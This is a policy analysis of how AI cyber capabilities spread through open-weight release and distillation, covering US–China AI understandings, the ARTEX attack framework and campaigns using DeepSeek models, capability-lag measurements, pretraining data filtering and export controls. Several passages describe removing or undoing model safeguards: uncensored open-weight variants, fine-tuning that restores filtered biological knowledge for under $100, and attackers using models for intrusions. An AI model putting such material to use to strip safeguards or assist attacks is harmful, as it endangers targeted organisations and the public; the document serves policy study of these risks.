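The United States and China put their first AI commitments of the autumn in writing after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that the White House announced the same two steps but called the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

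The claims that followed the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are harder to pin down. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the account from China's state news agency, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military AI. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

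| Understanding | Who stated it | What anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Whether the meetings take place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Whether it exists and whether messages arrive |
| AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | Nothing specific |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent, on television | Almost nothing without access to military command systems |
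| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference | Nothing until the two sides agree on their content |

Neither written commitment involves inspections, a register of chips or advance notice of training runs. The incident channel could still help in a crisis, but if one side sends no message, the other can't tell whether nothing has happened or someone is hiding an incident.

The military understanding would be difficult to verify even if it were put in writing. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. If an officer approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds without reading it, a log would still record that a human had authorised the operation, and an inspector could not tell from the log whether the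 officer had made a decision.

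## How openly released capabilities spread beyond control

Every check in an agreement applies to someone inspectors can identify, such as a developer or a data centre owner. After a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor any inspector knows who most of the model's users are.

### From publication to use by strangers

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face. Users can then download the model and run it on their own machines, or pay a hosting company to run it for them. The hosting company can see and refuse its customers' requests, but the developer cannot unless it is also the host.

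| Action | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on a user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what users ask | Developer | Hosting company | Only the user |
| Ban a user | Developer | Hosting company, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody |
| Correct a fault | Developer, for everyone at once | Each hosting company separately | Each user, if they choose to |
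| Withdraw the model | Developer | Each hosting company separately | Nobody |

Attackers have tried running open-weight models both through a hosting service and on their own machines. In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug, which got its commands from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* explains that the requests went through Hugging Face, which could in principle have blocked them even though Alibaba could not. Private use is harder to stop because no outside company can see the requests. The security company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with models on its own machines.

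The developer of a closed model can act on the misuse it sees. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, after it emerged that some use could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

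Removing a published model's safeguards is also cheap. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without them. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one common name for such versions, though that figure doesn't show how many people use them or for what.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The article also puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on such tasks, but an unfinished test is a weak basis for that comparison. CAISI did record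 refusals of openly malicious requests. The two findings could both be right if SaferAI's tasks looked like ordinary security work.

ARTEX, a program that directs AI models through the steps of breaking into a computer network, shows how little a recall achieves. A Chinese security engineer published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the engineer made the code unavailable on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. One espionage group began using ARTEX nine days after the withdrawal, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. ARTEX contains no model of its own, but people can copy and republish model weights in the same way.

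### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It roughly indicates how long defenders have before anyone can use today's best capabilities without safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in mid-2026 with two kinds of test.

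The first kind of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind used simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Each model attempted that attack ten times, using up to 100 million tokens each time.

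| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

UK AISI puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. This fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in network attacks. DeepSeek's model did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

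The narrow tasks are the stronger evidence, because UK AISI has many more of them than simulated networks. Network results are also harder to interpret, because a model that stalls halfway through may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may just be bad at following a long plan. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly, and the true lag could be shorter.

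Other measurements give similar results. CAISI's comparisons for GLM-5.2 imply lags of four months in cybersecurity and six overall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months. Cyber capabilities therefore don't seem to take much longer than others to reach open-weight models.

But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability if the leading models have just improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had observed. If the lag of four to seven months had held, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, but UK AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict this. On ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's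 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that tests of other open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, suggest the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply. Those tests didn't include GLM-5.3, so they can't settle how dangerous it is. Brockman also has a commercial interest in the question, because OpenAI's closed models compete with GLM-5.3.

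### Attackers who use DeepSeek

In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike reported two campaigns in which attackers ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek models. Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, ran the larger campaign. Over 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) adds that the group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and that a human operator chose the targets and stepped in when the program needed a decision.

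It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 organisations had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but this figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The other campaign stole customer data from South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The attacker also asked Claude, a closed model, to help find places to sell the data. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" in its judgment that the attacker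 was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

An FBI notice of 13 November describes the same preference more widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the Bureau as saying that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were "most prevalent" on the attackers' ARTEX systems it analysed. According to the FBI, this is because the models are capable and cheap and have little resistance to misuse.

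This evidence shows that attackers use models whose weights are public, but they may not have run the weights themselves. DeepSeek also sells access through its own service, where it could monitor and block attackers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that Vapor Panda "may" have run models in its own environment. In another ARTEX campaign, Amazon found attackers using stolen access keys to pay for AI services, which suggests that someone else was hosting the models.

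If these attackers relied on hosted services, the hosts' weak safeguards may have mattered more than open release. DeepSeek could then have made the attacks harder by policing its own customers. But open release limits how much that would help in the long run, because an attacker DeepSeek blocks can switch to another host or run a private copy.

### Distillation as a second route

A capability can also spread from a closed model without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. For each question *x* and teacher's answer *y*, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

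−ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. If the probability rises from 1% to 50%, the value falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The student learns from finished answers, so its developer doesn't have to work out how to produce them.

Developers often train smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones, a practice called distillation. It is controversial when a company does this with a competitor's model without permission. The competitor can ban the accounts involved but can't take back the answers already collected. If the company then publishes the new model's weights, some of the original model's capability becomes available to everyone without its safeguards.

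The US agencies' accusation of September 2026 concerned Chinese developers in general, but in June researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested that a specific model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Outsiders would find the claim hard to prove from the model's answers alone. Two models can resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same public text, which now includes many chatbot answers posted online. The test results also differ. Graphistry and another security company, Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, whereas UK AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5. A distilled model could produce both results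 if it had learned some tasks from its teachers better than others.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at writing attacks. One possible reason is that a distilled model learns only what is in the answers of the model it was trained on, and closed models often refuse to write attack code. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, though a distilled model that is good at general programming might acquire those skills in other ways.

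### What still slows the spread

A published model is useful only to someone who can afford to run it. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. For now, the most capable open-weight models may therefore pose less threat than cheaper ones that are good enough for attacks.

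*Illustration 9: the cost of one intrusion.* CrowdStrike estimated that ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input during one of Vapor Panda's intrusions. UK AISI gives the cost of a 100-million-token network attack at advertised prices as about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Multiplying by 14 gives

- Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $1,190
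- GLM-5.2: about $640
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: about $17.

The real costs would differ, because tests and intrusions use different proportions of input and output, and Vapor Panda may have used another DeepSeek model. Still, $17 would deter almost no one. Two hundred intrusions of that size would cost about $3,300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $238,000 with Opus. A government could afford either, but a lone criminal might be able to afford only DeepSeek.

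An open model's skill also limits how it can be used. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had similar technical depth to leading closed models on short, well-defined tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios. It had trouble carrying out plans with many interdependent steps. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 did better on narrow tasks than in simulated networks.

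A skilled person can make up for this weakness by supervising the model. Vapor Panda was already a sophisticated group, and ARTEX mostly made it faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The security company Kaspersky described a separate campaign in which the attackers broke in by hand and used an AI model only later. Rohit Nambiar of Google said in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* that there is no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

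People with little skill benefit too, though the evidence is thinner. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. One person probably carried out the South Korean attacks, and attacks on the country's financial companies exposed the data of about 67,000 people. But nobody has said how skilled that person already was.

An intruder also has to avoid detection long enough to achieve something. Meyers says organisations can still detect AI-assisted attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock, because the methods are mostly familiar. ARTEX also generates a lot of suspicious traffic. The speed of the attacks makes defence difficult, since some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

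Attacks have increased despite these limits. TeamT5 says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. This is one company's count, and the groups might have become more active even without AI.

### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

An attack that used an open-weight model might have happened without it. Marginal risk is therefore a difference between two quantities:

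marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term is hard to estimate because it depends on what attackers would otherwise have done. The South Korean attacker already had access to GLM-5.3, Grok and Claude, so losing DeepSeek might have made little difference. But Charles Li of TeamT5 says hackers also want Western models and must work much harder to get past their safeguards. If so, a capable model with weak safeguards makes attacks easier even when a better model exists.

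Assessing each release separately can also miss a gradual increase in danger.

*Illustration 10: ten small additions.* Suppose that developers agree not to publish any model that raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by more than 10% above its level at the time. They then publish ten models in turn, and each raises it by 5%. Every model passes, but the total increase is

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%.

With one release every two months, this would take less than two years. The small additions that worry Bengio and colleagues go unnoticed here because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

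A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a chosen year, would show the whole increase. But it would be a poor guide for the developer of the tenth model, because most of the 63% would remain even if that developer published nothing. The moving baseline is better for deciding whether to publish a particular model, while a government deciding how much total risk to accept needs the fixed one. The government also has to count the benefits, which can accumulate too. For example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its own systems.

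Even a careful estimate of marginal risk can go out of date after release. DeepSeek had published V4 Pro by May 2026, and ARTEX, which can connect to almost any language model, appeared in July. Nobody assessing V4 Pro in May could have tested the two together. The developer of a closed model could have responded to ARTEX by watching for its requests and blocking them. DeepSeek could do this on its own service, but not on copies that other people had already downloaded.

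## Attempts to restrict capabilities before and after release

Nobody can recall published weights, so restrictions are most likely to work before publication. Developers can keep hazardous material out of the training data, weaken the finished model or keep its weights private. Governments can require a licence to export the weights.

### Filtering the training data

Developers add most safeguards after the main training run, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by suppressing hazardous knowledge. That knowledge usually remains in the weights, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make it accessible again. Developers can instead filter hazardous text out of the data before training, so the model never learns from it.

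O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. In the first stage of filtering, a program searched every document for terms taken from a collection of 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and more than 90% of the training documents passed without further review. In the second stage, a small language model could read the rest and separate hazardous documents from ordinary biology, which took less than 1% of the compute used for training. Erring on the side of removing too much, they skipped the second stage in the main phase of training and dropped everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents.

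The researchers tested the models with harmless questions about the science behind biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

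The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

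A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

*Illustration 11: the cost of putting the knowledge back.* By the formula in Illustration 5, fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes

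6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100.

Computing power is therefore a weak obstacle, but good data may be a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous text would be harder to assemble. Someone with the expertise to assemble it would also need the model's help less.

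Later studies confirm that filtering works but differ on how long its effect lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and today's largest have more than a thousand times as many.

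Biologists also use specialised models trained on protein or DNA sequences, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave viruses out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that nobody had fully tested this precaution against fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues did so with protein models of up to 3 billion weights. Without viral proteins in its training data, the largest model was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but no worse with other proteins. Most of the loss was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza.

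Restoring the largest model's performance took 12 to 20 H100-hours and cost $47 to $79. Viral protein sequences are also in public databases, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that may protect a filtered language model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the gap harder to fill by alternating normal training with steps that push the model away from the unwanted material. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to Illustration 11, the attacker would have to process six billion tokens of relevant text, which would take about a week on one H100. The attacker could afford the week, but that much text on biological weapons might be hard to find.

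### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Dangerous biological knowledge consists largely of specific facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering training data works against it but does little against general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

A model learns to attack software mostly by learning how software works. Finding a flaw means spotting where code does something its author didn't intend, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. Developers could filter published attacks and hacking-tool manuals out of the training data, but the model might still infer much of the missing material from ordinary code. Removing the ordinary code as well would ruin the model as a programming assistant, one of the main uses customers pay for. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as its example of the conflict between safety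 and usefulness, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating offensive hacking from defence as an open question.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which labels hazardous text during training instead of deleting it, offers some practical evidence of the overlap. In biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. In cybersecurity, the study used 849 labelled hazardous documents and needed another 4,173 unlabelled ones from the same field, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless security questions.

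### What four Chinese developers did in 2026

If a developer can't keep a skill out of a model, it can try to weaken the skill afterwards or withhold the weights. In November 2026, Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported that four leading Chinese developers had taken precautions before release.

| Developer | Model | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Launched it without publishing the weights |
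| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before releasing it in November |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced its offensive cyber abilities |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights |

Alibaba took the strictest precaution by withholding the weights, though it can still publish them later. It can charge for access in the meantime, so it may also have had commercial reasons. Z.ai's warnings gave some defenders a head start, but by October CrowdStrike had reported an attacker using GLM-5.3 against South Korean financial companies.

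Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions are harder to judge because Ding and Anderson don't report how the companies made them or how much ability the models lost. If a company only suppressed the skills in a finished model, anyone with the weights could restore them fairly easily. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

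Ding and Anderson connect these precautions with export controls that Beijing proposed in October. The connection is plausible for Tencent, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, before the proposal. Developers may also be worried themselves. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm.

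DeepSeek, whose models are popular with attackers, is not among the four.

*Illustration 12: one developer publishes.* Suppose that five developers reach the same dangerous capability in months 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and that each would normally publish its weights at once. If only the fifth developer publishes, the public gets the capability seven months later than it otherwise would. If only the second publishes, the delay is one month, and if only the first does, there is no delay. Restraint by four of the five developers could therefore delay public access by anywhere from zero to seven months, depending on when the remaining developer reaches the capability.

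### American controls on model weights

A government can apply the same rule to every developer in its territory. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited chip exports and introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Some companies from the United States and its close allies were exempt from the licence requirement. ChinaTalk (2026) traces the 10²⁶ figure to a 2023 order by President Biden and notes that a Californian law, SB 53, also uses it.

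The control did not apply to open-weight models, however powerful. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and officials judged that the benefits of open release still outweighed the risks. They also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because restricting them would achieve little when a stronger model was free to download. Each better open-weight model would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence.

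The rule could have made it harder for a foreign company to legally obtain the weights of a leading closed model, but it would not have stopped an American developer from publishing the weights of an equally powerful model. It was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries.

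In 2026 the department tried a much narrower measure, of a kind that can work only for closed models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, one of the company's newest models. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities described the measure as a ban on foreigners using two AI models, and its 6 July issue reported that Washington had withdrawn the measure.

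### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

China's draft export control regime is intended to separate attack from defence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposed bans cover AI that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, and only if it performed well enough on specified benchmarks.

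Exporting a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, would also require a licence if the model met any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk compared these thresholds with existing Chinese models.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses strong models that needed less compute |
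| Two trillion parameters (weights) | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can make its model slightly smaller |
| Global top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body, and rankings disagree |

These thresholds identify leading models, which aren't always the most dangerous ones. None of DeepSeek's models has two trillion parameters, though one might qualify through a ranking. A huge model would need a licence even if it couldn't hack. The thresholds make more sense if the aim is partly commercial, and ChinaTalk thinks the rules on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead emphasises the danger of non-state actors misusing AI against infrastructure and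 government systems.

The draft leaves foreigners considerable access. It exempts any AI technology that is already public, whether through open release or an academic paper. The first release of a large model might still require a licence, because its weights are not yet public. The ministry has promised automatic licensing for open-source technology, with immediate clearance once a company files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice, as Shivam reports. Automatic clearance would give Beijing a record of each release but little power to stop one, though the procedure could become a strong control on open models if officials can hold up a filing.

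ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, which would bring forward releases that the rule might otherwise delay.

Under the draft, foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and other online services. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence. The draft would therefore do little to stop a hacker who pays for a Chinese model over the internet.

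The consultation closed on 15 November, and no report of a final version had appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. Under one part already in force, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers already under way. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release.

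### Earlier controls that caught defenders

In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with short keys, typically of 40 bits, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found such a key in eight days by trying the possibilities on his institute's computers. People abroad who used the export version of an American web browser therefore had weak protection for their purchases and bank details, while a determined criminal could get strong encryption elsewhere.

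The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and it stopped requiring licences for most publicly available source code. But the weak encryption settings remained in a lot of software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use them.

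Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that these restrictions mainly delayed defenders. The weak browsers support her view. One purpose of the controls was to help American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. They may have done so, but outsiders can't easily measure that benefit.

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. Members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to the technology for developing it.

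Security researchers produce much the same technology when they find a flaw and write a sample attack to show the software's maker that the flaw is real. In May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls, and security companies objected that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The department abandoned its proposal and asked the other members to change the international text.

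In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Legitimate researchers had waited four years for these exemptions. The American version took effect only in March 2022, with a further exception for many exports of security tools. A similar mistake in an AI rule could last through several generations of models, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only months. China's proposed licence for AI that finds software flaws could cause the same problem if the final text doesn't protect researchers who report flaws to foreign software makers.

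### Who is delayed

How long a measure delays someone depends on what they already have. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of user.

| Measure | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biological data | Possibly a long delay, unless someone shares a retrained copy | Days of computing, plus the time to find good data | Little delay, since it has its own experts and data |
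| Suppressing a skill in a finished model | Until someone shares a restored copy | Little delay | Little delay |
| Withholding the weights | Until another developer publishes a similar model | The same, unless the group gets past the service's safeguards | Until it steals the weights or builds its own model |
| Licensing exports of weights | Little delay if online services and public models are exempt | Little delay for the same reason | Some delay in getting a foreign closed model legally |

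Of these measures, filtering seems the most useful against novices in biology, where the evidence is best, though even that evidence comes from tests of harmless substitutes in small models. In cybersecurity, withholding the weights has the strongest effect, but that effect ends once any capable developer publishes its own.

Licensing also delays people who obey the law. A hospital that wants a restricted foreign model on its own servers has to wait for approval, while an attacker can use a stolen access key or a copy someone else has posted.

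## The argument that defenders need the tools attackers have

Opponents of restriction often have cases like that hospital in mind, where the defender waits for permission and the attacker doesn't. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers have capable AI models, or soon will, whatever restrictions a government imposes.
2. Defenders can't protect themselves from those attackers without comparable models.
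3. Defenders who get comparable models will turn them into better protection.
4. That protection is worth more than any help the same access gives attackers.

They conclude that defenders should have models comparable to those of their attackers.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. If wider access helped attackers more than defenders, defenders would be better off if nobody had access. The conclusion doesn't specify how defenders should get the models. A developer could give access only to vetted organisations, sell monitored access or publish the weights.

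### Three needs behind one argument

The best-known statement of the argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies published on 24 July. Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI joined within days although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

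The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but they oppose a ban because "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. An incident responder has to give the model real attack commands and malicious code and ask what they do, so a model that refuses such material is useless for this work, however capable it is. A researcher simulating a threat, by contrast, needs a model with about the same skill as the attacker to reproduce what the attacker can do.

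*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, by security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), focuses more on finding flaws. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to check their own software and repair it before release. Saxe wants developers to make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, and to publish stronger American open-weight models as well. Saxe also supports publishing for a reason separate from defensive access, fearing that companies will otherwise let models under Chinese influence run commands on their servers.

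Treasury Secretary Bessent made a third kind of argument in November. According to The Straits Times, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Keeping a lead requires a better model than the opponent's, and publishing that model's weights would give the lead away.

| Who needs the model | What it must do | Would an older model be enough? | Would publishing the best model help? |
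|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Process attack material without refusing | Often | Yes, but so would a hosted model that accepts such material |
| Researcher reproducing a threat | Match the attacker's skill | Only if attackers also use an older one | Yes, but attackers would get it too |
| State keeping a lead | Exceed its rivals' skill | No | No |

Bessent's argument and the letter therefore support different policies, even though both describe advanced AI as a defence.

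### The case for restricting access

Jaya Baloo, who opposes restriction, fairly summarised the case for it in her interview with Help Net Security. A capable model lets people draw on years of expertise through a simple interface. Elite government hackers already have that expertise, so the main worry is that many more people could carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions may not stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and delay them.

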